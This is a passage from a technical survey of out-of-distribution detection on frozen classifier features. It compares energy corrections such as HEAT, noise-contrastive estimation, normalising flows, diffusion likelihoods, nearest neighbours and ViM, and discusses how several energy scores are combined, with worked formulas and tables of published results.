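log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] = log [p(z) / q(z)].

The correction is minus this logit, or log q(z) − log p(z), which is the ideal correction from the start of this section. In the four-cell example, the best classifier gives cell 1 a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.6 and cell 2 a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 1/3, so their corrections are −0.405 and +0.693. Cells 3 and 4 get a probability of one half and a correction of zero. Unlike maximum likelihood, the method determines the constant, so the corrected density already sums to one and there is no Z_θ to estimate.

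*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* gives the algorithm for a network that represents the whole log density, up to a constant, rather than a correction to q. In that setup, q only supplies the noise. For OOD detection, a correction has the advantage that q still determines the score in regions that contained neither data nor noise during training.

HEAT with short chains is closer to this method than it first appears. If the chains hardly move, h is almost the same as q, and the penalised correction derived above becomes

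E = (q − p) / (2λ (p + q)) = (1 − 2D) / (2λ).

Both methods then learn a function of the same classification probability, but with different scales:

| Probability D of being a training feature | Noise-contrastive correction | HEAT's correction at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +4.60 | +0.049 |
| 0.33 | +0.69 | +0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.41 | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | −4.60 | −0.049 |

Lowering the probability from 0.33 to 0.01 multiplies the noise-contrastive correction by more than six and HEAT's by about three. HEAT's correction is bounded, so even a very confident network can't completely outweigh the mixture near the data. The noise-contrastive correction is unbounded, but it gives a proper estimate of the density when the classifier is accurate, and it needs no penalty weight or temperature to make the two terms comparable.

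Noise-contrastive estimation can work poorly when the classification is too easy. Suppose that p and q are both Gaussian in 512 dimensions with the same covariance, and that the mean of q is off by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. The error in each coordinate is modest, but the best classifier makes only about one mistake in 130 million. With 50,000 training features, the two groups would be perfectly separated. Many different networks would classify them equally well, but their logits could be very different, so the data would provide little information about the true ratio p/q.

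Langevin chains can in principle solve this, because their samples improve as the correction improves, which keeps the comparison difficult. But the chains must move far enough, and those in the 2022 experiment hardly moved. Another solution is to improve the starting density during training. In 2020, Gao and colleagues used a normalizing flow as the source of noise and trained it together with the energy-based model, so the noise became harder to tell from the data. This approach loses the stability of a mixture fitted in two passes over the data.

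Lafon and colleagues discuss noise-contrastive estimation as related work but train their own correction with Langevin chains, so it is unclear how much the chains improve on noise-contrastive estimation for classifier features. Comparing the two would take little extra work, since both methods can use the same features, mixture and network. The comparison would be most informative if samples from the mixture were scaled to unit length, because a classifier could otherwise separate them from real features by length alone.

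## Flows, diffusion models and nearest neighbours on the same features

An energy correction is one of several ways to model features more flexibly than a Gaussian mixture does. Normalising flows and diffusion models also train a neural network, but they don't need Langevin chains and their densities integrate to one. Nearest-neighbour scores require no training. All of these methods work on the same frozen feature vectors.

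### Normalising flows

A normalising flow learns an invertible map F that turns the distribution of the features into a standard normal distribution. The density of a feature vector then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

p(z) = n(F(z)) · |det J(z)|,

where n is the standard normal density and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of F at z. The determinant corrects for how much F stretches or shrinks the space around z. For example, F(z) = z/2 turns a bell curve of variance 4 into one of variance 1. At z = 2, n(1) is 0.242 and the derivative is ½, so the density is 0.121, which is the correct value for a bell curve of variance 4.

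Computing the determinant of a general 512 × 512 matrix for every input is slow, so flows use layers that make the determinant easy to compute. An affine coupling layer splits z into two halves, z₁ and z₂. It leaves z₁ unchanged and replaces z₂ with z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁), where s and t are neural networks. Because the output still contains z₁, a program can recompute s(z₁) and t(z₁) and undo the step. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Shuffling the coordinates between layers lets the flow change all of them. Training maximises the log density of the training features directly, and scoring takes one pass through the flow.

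### A flow as a correction to a Gaussian

*Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020), published two years before the first HEAT paper, uses a flow to correct a Gaussian. Its method, ResFlow, relies on the fact that a linear flow fitted by maximum likelihood is a Gaussian. The best linear map subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation along each principal direction. ResFlow follows this map with ten coupling layers, whose networks s and t initially output zero. The layers therefore change nothing at first, and training starts from the Gaussian density, as HEAT's starts from the mixture.

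ResFlow shares the linear map between classes but trains separate coupling layers for each class, at several depths of the classifier. On CIFAR-100, holding out 10,000 images for validation leaves about 400 training images per class.

ResFlow reached an AUROC of 98.4% on first-layer features from a CIFAR-100 ResNet, with TinyImageNet as the OOD data, compared with 97.0% for the Gaussian. An ordinary flow also reached 97.0%, but its AUROC started far lower and improved erratically. Starting from a simple density therefore seems to make flows easier to train, as it does for energy-based models.

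The full detector's gains are harder to interpret because it also weights the layers and shifts the pixels of each test image, as Lee and colleagues' detector does. With CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN as OOD, the Gaussian detector reached an AUROC of 66.2% and ResFlow 87.2% when both were tuned on adversarially altered images. When both were tuned on real OOD images, the Gaussian detector reached 98.2% and ResFlow 99.0%. Changing the tuning data therefore improved the Gaussian detector by 32 points, more than replacing the Gaussian density with ResFlow's did under either tuning method.

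### Whether invertibility holds flows back

Lafon and colleagues argue that invertibility limits how expressive a flow can be and makes its correction less accurate. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) proposes a similar hypothesis and adds that an energy function can reduce its input to fewer dimensions, while an ordinary flow cannot. There is a good mathematical reason for concern, because a continuous invertible map cannot split one bell curve into separate clusters. A single flow therefore has to leave thin bridges of density between classes. ResFlow largely avoids this problem by fitting a separate flow to each class.

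Lafon and colleagues write that HEAT significantly outperforms ResFlow in their experiments, but their CIFAR and ImageNet result tables have no ResFlow row. The best available test comes from Cook and colleagues, who trained a ten-block Glow flow on unit-length features without class labels. Their results with a ResNet-50 and ImageNet as the ID data can be compared with Lafon and colleagues' because the two papers' AUROCs for the logit energy agree to within 0.1 points on every dataset.

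| Score, AUROC | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 81.8 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 98.2 | 82.8 |
| SSD+ (Gaussian) | 90.7 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 98.8 | 88.0 |
| Logit energy | 90.6 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

The Gaussian score beat the flow on all four datasets. The flow did better on Swin-T, a transformer, where it averaged 86.0%, compared with 76.8% for the logit energy. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the flow scored 96.1% on SVHN but only 85.9% on CIFAR-100, below the logit energy's 88.4%.

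These results fit the objection, but other findings by Cook and colleagues suggest that expressiveness was not the main problem. Detection depended little on the flow's architecture and was often best after a few epochs, well before the flow modelled the training features accurately. In one run, AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.1% at the start of training to 84.4% after 999 more epochs. Cook and colleagues therefore trained every flow they reported for a single epoch.

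Unit-length features may explain part of this. They lie on a sphere, which has no thickness, so a flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating its density in an ever thinner layer around the sphere. Halving the layer's thickness adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the log density of every feature on the sphere, whether ID or OOD, which would explain why the likelihood of the OOD data also rose during training. It would not explain the fall in AUROC, which Cook and colleagues suggest is due to overfitting. ResFlow, which does not scale its features to unit length, improved steadily with training in the first-layer experiment.

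### How a diffusion model gives a likelihood

To train a diffusion model, one adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to each feature vector and trains a network to predict that noise. The prediction can be converted into an estimate of ∇_z log p_t(z), the gradient of the log density of the noisy features at noise level t. Training needs no samples from the model because the noisy examples are made from the data.

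The probability-flow equation uses this slope to move a feature vector, without any randomness, from the data at t = 0 to nearly pure noise at t = 1:

dz/dt = v(z, t), where v(z, t) = a(z, t) − ½ b(t)² ∇_z log p_t(z).

The functions a and b come from the noise schedule. The path can be run backwards, so the equation acts like a flow with infinitely many tiny layers. The log density is

log p(z) = log n(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ div v dt,

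where z(1) is the end of the path. The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives ∂v_i/∂z_i and measures how fast nearby paths spread apart. In one dimension, v = −(log 2)z ends the path at z/2 and makes the integral −log 2, which gives the same density as the flow example above.

Computing the divergence exactly takes one backward pass per coordinate, so programs estimate it with a random vector ε of signs or normal noise. If J is now the matrix of derivatives of v, the average of εᵀJε over ε equals the divergence. The resulting likelihood contains errors from the network, the numerical solver and this random estimate, although it is often called exact.

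### Results with diffusion models

In April 2025, Ding and colleagues trained a network with 12 residual blocks on the features of several image encoders. Training took about 12 minutes on an RTX 4090 GPU, and the network scored about 1,500 feature vectors per second. One version used no class labels, while the class-conditional version also received the class predicted by the classifier. The next table gives average AUROC over four OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID data.

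| Backbone | Diffusion, no labels | Diffusion, class-conditional | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 92.5 |
| Swin | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| DeiT | 82.9 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-50d | 83.2 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 89.7 |
| BiT | 81.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| RepVGG | 82.0 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 87.8 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the ViT result, where the class-conditional model had the best average of all the methods tested. On the other five backbones, both diffusion models did worse than the Mahalanobis score and nearest neighbours. The gap was largest on the three convolutional networks, ResNet-50d, BiT and RepVGG. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' features, which have 2,048 or more coordinates, may need a larger diffusion network.

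On DINOv2 features, diffusion models with a better likelihood on ID validation data also detected OOD inputs better. Cook and colleagues found the opposite for flows, so their advice to stop training early may not carry over to other density models.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a theoretical reason for using likelihood. Ranking inputs by the ratio of OOD density to ID density gives the best possible AUROC. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, the OOD density is constant, so ranking by low ID density is optimal. However, changing coordinates can make an even spread uneven, and it changes the ID density too. Suppose the ID density is e⁻ᶻ for positive z. The density is higher at z = 0.5 than at z = 2, but in the coordinate u = 1 − e⁻²ᶻ it becomes eᶻ/2, which reverses the order. The theorem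 therefore supports density scores only on features where it is reasonable to assume that OOD inputs are evenly spread.

Their August 2025 experiments used a diffusion model on ResNet-18 features from the OpenOOD benchmark. They tested the full likelihood and also log n(z(1)) alone, which leaves out the divergence integral. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

| ID data | Full likelihood | End of the path only | Nearest neighbours |
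|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 / 91.7 | 89.4 / 92.5 | 90.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 75.9 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.2 / 63.8 | 59.1 / 71.1 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

On ImageNet-200, the full likelihood was close to chance for near-OOD inputs. A single Gaussian with diagonal covariance did better, at 70.9%, and took less than a minute to fit on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a V100 GPU. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. Leaving out the integral improved detection on two of the three ID datasets, which suggests that the estimated likelihood was not the models' best score.

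Their most stable score compares the network's noise-prediction errors across classes rather than estimating a density. It adds the maximum amount of noise to a feature vector and measures how well the network predicts that noise when given each of the classifier's five most likely classes. The score is high if one class gives a clearly smaller error than the others. It reached 80.9% on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, slightly below nearest neighbours.

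The evidence for using features instead of pixels is stronger than the evidence for using diffusion instead of simpler densities. In Ding and colleagues' comparison (Section 1), a diffusion model ranked SVHN correctly on features but not on CIFAR-10 pixels. Järve and colleagues rely on earlier work for the failure on pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* collects results showing that some pixel-based diffusion methods do detect SVHN. Two of them, which compare an image with its reconstruction instead of computing a likelihood, reached 99% on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. On CIFAR-100 they reached only 61% and 78%, while a diffusion likelihood on DINOv2 features reached 96%.

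### Nearest neighbours

In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed scoring an input by the distance r from its feature vector to the k-th nearest training feature, after scaling all features to unit length. This distance is a simple density estimate. If k of the N training features lie within distance r of z, the density there is roughly

p(z) ≈ k / (N · V · rᵈ),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Taking minus the logarithm gives d log r plus a constant, so ranking by r is the same as ranking by the estimated density. The density values themselves are useless in many dimensions, since doubling r divides the estimate by 2⁵¹² when d = 512. The ranking doesn't depend on this factor.

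The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters and needs no class labels, but it has to store the training features. For CIFAR-10 with 512 coordinates, these take about 100 megabytes. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so with 2,048 coordinates the features take about 10.5 gigabytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the means and shared covariance of a Gaussian mixture. An exhaustive search of the ImageNet features needs about 2.6 billion multiplications per input, more than half the number ResNet-50 uses to classify the image. Approximate search is faster but can miss some neighbours.

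The user also has to choose k. Ding and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and found 50 worked best. They note, however, that choosing k requires a calibration dataset and that the best value may differ between datasets and backbones.

Nearest neighbours do well on near-OOD inputs when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. Lafon and colleagues measured AUROCs of 90.3% on CIFAR-100 and 90.6% on TinyImageNet for nearest neighbours, against 89.0% and 89.5% for the Gaussian mixture. Järve and colleagues compared nine scores and found that nearest neighbours had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, but scores based on logits did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 from the flow comparison above, nearest neighbours averaged 84.7%, between the flow and the Gaussian score.

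*Tippett-minimum Fusion* is mainly about combining diffusion models from several encoders, but it also compares nearest neighbours with a diffusion likelihood on each encoder separately. The AUROCs below are for diffusion models trained on standardised features.

| Encoder | Score | CIFAR-10 as ID: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 as ID: SVHN | CIFAR-100 as ID: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 as ID: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
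| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 91.1 | 93.0 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| CLIP | Diffusion | 84.1 | 97.7 | 70.6 | 90.3 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 97.6 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 88.1 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion | 96.3 | 85.9 | 92.3 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 77.5 | 97.0 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion | 77.0 | 76.2 | 62.7 | 51.9 |

Nearest neighbours do better in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions are all on CLIP. The near-OOD differences are mostly small. The diffusion model can be far worse on SVHN, which is surprising because that dataset is so distant. This shows that a learned density can fail away from its training data.

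*Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that adapts the boundary to each direction. It places a cone around the line from a class mean to each training feature, wide enough to include that feature's k-th nearest neighbour by angle. Each cone's distance limit is the mean distance of the ID features inside it plus two standard deviations. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-100 with contrastive training. However, the method also uses the ID test features to set these limits, which can make these results too optimistic.

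### When an energy correction is worth training

HEAT and the diffusion models can be compared on a ViT, because Lafon and colleagues and Ding and colleagues report the same Mahalanobis results on the same four OOD datasets, so their evaluations appear to match. HEAT averaged an AUROC of 96.5% and an FPR95 of 16.4%, compared with 96.4% and 17.1% for the class-conditional diffusion model and 96.0% and 19.5% for the Mahalanobis score. HEAT's result combines several corrected energies, so a single correction may gain less.

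The normalised likelihoods of flows and diffusion models are little help in choosing between them, because a detector that uses a single model only has to rank inputs. Current evidence favours trying a Gaussian mixture and nearest neighbours first. An energy correction is worth training if the mixture detects far-OOD inputs well but near-OOD inputs poorly, especially if storing all the training features is impractical. A diffusion model is a reasonable alternative on a ViT but, judging by the results, not on a convolutional network. ResFlow is the closest substitute for an energy correction, since it also starts from a Gaussian and avoids Langevin sampling, but it needs a separate flow for each class.

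| Estimator | Exact likelihood | Sampling from the model in training | Behaviour far from the data | Cost of scoring one input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Yes | No | Energy rises with squared distance | Distances to the class means | Strong on far-OOD; depends on feature scaling |
| Energy correction | No, Z is unknown | Yes, short Langevin chains | Follows the mixture if the correction stays small | Mixture plus one pass through a small network | Modest gains over the mixture in Lafon and colleagues |
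| Normalising flow | Yes | No | Depends on the learned map | One pass, or one per class for ResFlow | Mixed: gains in Zisselman and Tamar, below a Gaussian on ResNet-50 |
| Diffusion model | Numerical estimate | No | Not guaranteed; poor on SVHN with some encoders | Many network passes, 200 with Järve and colleagues' solver | Good on ViT, weaker on five other backbones in Ding and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours | No, a rough estimate | No training | Distance rises, up to 2 for unit-length features | Search through stored features | Strong on CIFAR-10 near-OOD; mixed on ImageNet |

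## Combining energy terms into one score

HEAT corrects three starting energies separately: the Gaussian mixture on average-pooled features, a second mixture on the standard deviation of each channel, and the logit energy. It then merges the three corrected energies with a fixed formula, a step that Lafon and colleagues call composition. For K energies, the composed energy is

E_β(z) = (1/β) log ∑_k exp(β E_k(z)).

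To combine the energies, the user chooses one number, β, without any training, whereas the layer weights in Lee and colleagues' detector and ResFlow must be trained. Composition also adds little computation, because one pass through the backbone supplies all three energies. In Lafon and colleagues' ImageNet timings, the energies added about 4% to the time a ResNet-50 needs, while an ensemble of five networks takes five times as long as one.

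### From the minimum to the maximum

Let M be the largest of the K energies at some point. For positive β, the sum is at least exp(βM), because it includes that term, and at most K exp(βM). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

M ≤ E_β ≤ M + (log K)/β.

As β grows, the last term vanishes and E_β approaches the maximum. For negative β, the smallest energy m has the largest exponential. The same steps give

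m + (log K)/β ≤ E_β ≤ m,

so E_β approaches the minimum as β goes to minus infinity.

When β is close to zero, expanding the exponentials gives

E_β ≈ (log K)/β + Ē + (β/2) V,

where Ē is the mean of the K energies at that point and V is their variance. The first term grows without limit as β approaches zero, but it is the same for every input and doesn't affect ranking. Subtracting it leaves the mean. Lafon and colleagues describe β = 0 as the sum of the energies, which is K times the mean and so ranks inputs identically. A program can't evaluate the formula at β = 0 and has to compute the mean directly.

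Putting 1/K inside the logarithm removes the constant for every β. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses this formula to combine the losses of individual training examples, and its special cases include the average, largest and smallest loss.

Because of the variance term, a small positive β raises the score of an input on which the energies disagree, and a small negative β lowers it.

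### Two inputs that the rules rank differently

Suppose two energies each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID data. Input A has energies 3.0 and 0.0, and input B has energies 1.6 and 1.6. The next table uses the version of the formula with 1/K inside the logarithm.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | More unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.0 | 1.6 | B |
| −1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | B |
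| 0 (mean) | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| 1 | 2.36 | 1.6 | A |
| +∞ (maximum) | 3.0 | 1.6 | A |

The order changes at a β of about 0.09, so a small change in β can matter for inputs like these.

The maximum catches inputs for which only one energy is high. For example, a photograph of a texture that the classifier labels confidently could have a very high Gaussian mixture energy but an ordinary logit energy. The mean catches inputs for which both energies are slightly high, such as a near-OOD animal, because it adds up weak evidence. The minimum is high only if every energy is high, so it misses inputs that only one energy can detect.

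Each rule also changes the scores of ID inputs, and therefore the threshold, so ranking two inputs is not enough to compare the rules. If the two energies are independent and normally distributed on ID data, the thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs are as follows.

| Rule | Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First energy alone | 1.64 | flagged | accepted |
| Maximum | 1.95 | flagged | accepted |
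| Mean | 1.16 | flagged | flagged |
| Minimum | 0.76 | accepted | flagged |

The maximum needs a higher threshold because an ID input has two chances of a high energy. The mean has a lower threshold because independent fluctuations partly cancel, so it flags both A and B. This advantage depends on the energies being independent. If they were perfectly correlated on ID data, every rule would have a threshold of 1.64, and the mean would accept both inputs.

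### Products and mixtures of densities

Adding energies multiplies densities, as section 1 showed. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2000) proposed combining models this way and then renormalising the result. Each model in the product can represent just one constraint that the data satisfy. A point that violates any constraint gets a low density, even if it satisfies all the others.

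At β = −1, the composed energy is −log ∑_k exp(−E_k). Writing exp(−E_k) as Z_k p_k, where p_k is the normalised density of model k, turns this into

−log ∑_k Z_k p_k(z).

This is the energy of a mixture in which each model's weight is proportional to its normalising constant. A point has a high density under the mixture if it has a high density under at least one heavily weighted model. The weights are equal only if the constants are equal, and changing one constant can reverse the ranking of two points (section 1).

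In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) tested both operations on images. They trained one energy-based model on the position of an object in rendered scenes and another on its colour. When they sampled from the sum of the two energies, the position was right in 80% of images and the colour in 81%. With the position model alone, the colour was right in 20%, and with the colour model alone, the position was right in 13%. When they combined two positions with the β = −1 formula, the object appeared at one in 43% of images and at the other in 41%. They assumed equal normalising constants for this combination, and their estimates of the constants were similar.

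Lafon and colleagues cite this work as the basis of their composition, but their terms are less alike than Du and colleagues' image models. The two Gaussian mixtures model different vectors, one of channel means and one of channel standard deviations. The sum of their energies models both vectors together, and would be exactly right if the vectors were independent. A mixture of the two densities, at β = −1, isn't a density over both vectors, because the density of the channel means doesn't depend on the standard deviations and its integral over both vectors is therefore infinite. The logit energy and the average-pooled Gaussian mixture are functions of the same vector, so adding them counts some of the evidence twice.

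Du and colleagues also define negation, which subtracts one energy from another. HEAT's formula can't do this, but the relative Mahalanobis distance from section 2 has the same form, because it subtracts the energy of a background Gaussian.

### Putting the energies on one scale

As section 1 mentioned, Lafon and colleagues standardise each energy before composing them,

Ẽ_k = (E_k − m_k) / s_k,

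where m_k and s_k are its mean and standard deviation over the training features. Without this step, the energy with the widest spread would determine most of the ranking. By the estimate in section 4, the rescaled Gaussian mixture energy has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the logit energy had a standard deviation of 2, a plain sum would rank inputs almost entirely by the logit energy.

Standardisation also cancels any overall rescaling of an energy. Dividing the uncorrected mixture's energy by 1,000 divides its mean and deviation by 1,000 too, so Ẽ does not change. For a corrected mixture, the temperature still sets the correction's weight relative to the mixture.

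*TriScore* (2026) describes this same method, standardising on ID data and then averaging, as the standard way to combine post-hoc scores. Its own method combines the logit energy with two scores that measure how easily small changes to an input alter the classifier's output. It gives more weight to whichever score is most unusual for the current input, instead of taking a plain average. A positive β has a similar effect. With β = 1, a small change in input A's first energy affects the composed score twenty times as much as the same change in its second.

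Dividing an energy by s_k raises its density to the power 1/s_k, which changes its temperature. For a 512-dimensional Gaussian, whose energy has a standard deviation of 16, this multiplies the covariance matrix by 16 and makes the Gaussian four times as wide. At β = 0, the composed score therefore corresponds to a product of widened or narrowed densities. At β = −1, it corresponds to a mixture whose weights are proportional to the normalising constants of the standardised energies. These constants are unknown for a neural energy, so the weights are not chosen deliberately. The composed energy can therefore be used to rank inputs, but it is not a calibrated log density.

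Computing m_k and s_k from training features could also introduce errors, because the classifier has already fitted the training images and its logit energies may be lower and less spread out there than on new ID images. An error in m_k is harmless at β = 0, where it shifts every input's mean score equally, but it biases the maximum or minimum towards one energy. An error in s_k changes the weights under every rule. Using held-out ID features would avoid this problem with little extra work. Section 7 covers p-values, which replace the mean and deviation with each energy's whole ID distribution.

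### What composition gained on CIFAR

Lafon and colleagues tested every combination of their three corrected energies. Each cell in the next table gives the average FPR95, then the average AUROC, over six OOD datasets.

| Corrected energies | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, average pooling | 31.5 / 93.8 | 64.9 / 82.1 |
| Gaussian mixture, standard-deviation pooling | 30.7 / 93.2 | 68.5 / 80.6 |
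| Logit energy | 31.0 / 92.5 | 72.6 / 79.6 |
| Both Gaussian mixtures | 25.6 / 94.6 | 64.3 / 82.7 |
| Average-pooled mixture and logit energy | 28.0 / 94.1 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
| Standard-deviation mixture and logit energy | 23.6 / 94.6 | 66.6 / 82.1 |
| All three | 23.5 / 94.8 | 63.9 / 83.0 |

On CIFAR-10, combining all three energies reduces FPR95 from about 31% to 23.5%. Leaving out the average-pooled mixture raises FPR95 only to 23.6%. On CIFAR-100, combining all three improves on the best single energy by only one point. Adding the logit energy to the average-pooled mixture raises FPR95 from 64.9% to 65.5%, though AUROC improves slightly. Standardisation gives every energy the same weight however well it detects OOD inputs, and the logit energy is the weakest of the three on CIFAR-100. Finding better weights would require OOD data.

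Pairing the standard-deviation mixture with the logit energy gives the largest gain over the better energy in the pair on both ID datasets, 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Pairing the two Gaussian mixtures gains 5.1 and 0.6 points. Pairing the average-pooled mixture with the logit energy gains only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.6 on CIFAR-100. This is the only pair in which both energies are computed from the same feature vector, which suggests that their errors overlap more.

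Averages over six datasets may not show whether the composition beats the best single energy on each type of OOD input or only avoids the worst one. The next table compares the FPR95 of the full composition with that of the best of the three corrected energies on each dataset.

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10: best single | CIFAR-10: all three | CIFAR-100: best single | CIFAR-100: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
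| The other CIFAR dataset | 47.3 | 43.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 40.7 | 35.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| LSUN | 28.2 | 22.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Places | 33.8 | 27.4 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Textures | 13.3 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| SVHN | 0.8 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 21.7 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the composition beats the best single energy on five of the six datasets. Even picking the best single energy for each dataset would average 27.4%, which is worse than the composition's 23.5%. The energies must therefore provide different information about the same images. With CIFAR-100, the composition beats the best single energy on only two datasets, so it is more useful for avoiding a bad choice of energy than for improving on the best one.

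These results use β = 0, which takes the mean of the energy terms. Lafon and colleagues found that performance was stable over a range of β and best near zero, and they report that −1 did better than the value they used. They compared the values on OOD test data, as they did for the penalty weight λ. Without such data, the mean is a sensible default.

The ablation never composes the uncorrected energies, so it is unclear how much of the corrections' benefit remains after composition. On CIFAR-10, the corrections reduced the FPR95 of the three single energies by 1.6 to 3.6 points, and composition then reduced it by about another 7. If the corrections mainly fix errors that composition would fix anyway, composing the three uncorrected energies could bring the FPR95 close to 23.5% without training any network. Testing this would take a few minutes with stored features.

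### ViM and the virtual logit

An earlier detector combines two sources of evidence without training a network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the fact that many changes to a feature vector leave the logits unchanged. They measure how far a feature lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most, and turn this distance into the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The steps are:

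1. Shift the features so that the classifier's last layer has no bias term.
2. Find the D directions that account for most of the shifted training features, from the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X holds one feature per row.
3. For each input, remove the part of the feature that lies along those directions. The length r of what remains is the residual.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, which is the average largest logit on training data divided by the average residual.
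5. Add αr to the list of logits as a virtual logit and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

They used D = 1,000 for features with more than 1,500 coordinates and D = 512 for smaller ones. A ViT-B/16 has 768-dimensional features, so D = 512 leaves 256 directions for the residual. Using only the directions that the classifier ignores wouldn't work there, because the weight vectors of 1,000 ImageNet classes can span all 768 dimensions.

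If f_c are the logits, the score is exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + ∑_c exp(f_c)). Applying an increasing function to it leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

αr − log ∑_c exp(f_c) = αr + E_L.

ViM is therefore a sum of two energies, one from the features and one from the logits. Its softmax probability isn't a calibrated probability that an image is OOD. Suppose training images have an average largest logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, so α = 2. An image with these values, whose other logits are much smaller, has a virtual logit of 10 and gets an OOD probability of about one half, even though it is typical of the training set.

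The constant α matches the averages of the two terms, whereas HEAT matches their standard deviations. If the residual r hardly varied between images, αr would add nearly the same number to every score, even if α were large. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) avoids this problem by rescaling its feature scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit before adding them to the logits in the same way.

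Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six networks with ImageNet as the ID data. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Network | Logit energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 79.7 / 78.5 | 56.2 / 84.1 | 53.3 / 86.6 | 41.5 / 90.9 |
| RepVGG | 79.0 / 76.4 | 59.0 / 84.2 | 59.4 / 86.1 | 50.5 / 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | 78.4 / 71.1 | 58.6 / 87.0 | 55.7 / 88.3 | 52.6 / 89.2 |
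| ViT | 22.4 / 94.9 | 30.2 / 92.9 | 19.5 / 96.0 | 18.1 / 96.2 |
| Swin | 35.1 / 87.8 | 37.4 / 92.9 | 40.4 / 92.2 | 31.0 / 94.1 |
| DeiT | 70.1 / 72.8 | 74.1 / 84.2 | 73.2 / 85.0 | 70.0 / 85.3 |

ViM beats both of its parts on every network. On DeiT, however, its FPR95 is almost the same as the logit energy's and worse than the 66.4% of plain softmax confidence. Multiplying α by other factors generally made detection worse, which supports the default. ViM's gain was smaller when OOD features had short residuals. On BiT, the average residual length was 4.7 for iNaturalist, where ViM ranked third, and 8.2 for Textures, where it ranked first.

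ViM also gives a rough idea of how well combined terms work without learned corrections. On Lafon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its average FPR95 was 28.8%, close to the 28.0% of the corrected average-pooled mixture combined with the corrected logit energy. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the corrected pair had a larger lead, at 65.5% against 68.8%. ViM's residual differs from a Gaussian mixture, so these comparisons only partly substitute for the missing ablation.

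### Terms that fail together

Many detectors now combine the logit energy with a feature score, as *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes. The benefit depends heavily on how correlated the terms are. The mean of K standardised energies with correlation ρ between each pair has a standard deviation on ID data of

√((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K).

Suppose three energies each have a standard deviation of 1 on ID data, and an OOD input raises each of them by 2 above its ID average. If the energies are independent, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the input's mean energy is about 3.5 standard deviations above the ID average. This gap falls to 2.4 standard deviations if each pair of energies has a correlation of 0.5, and to 2 if the correlation is 1, the same as with a single energy.

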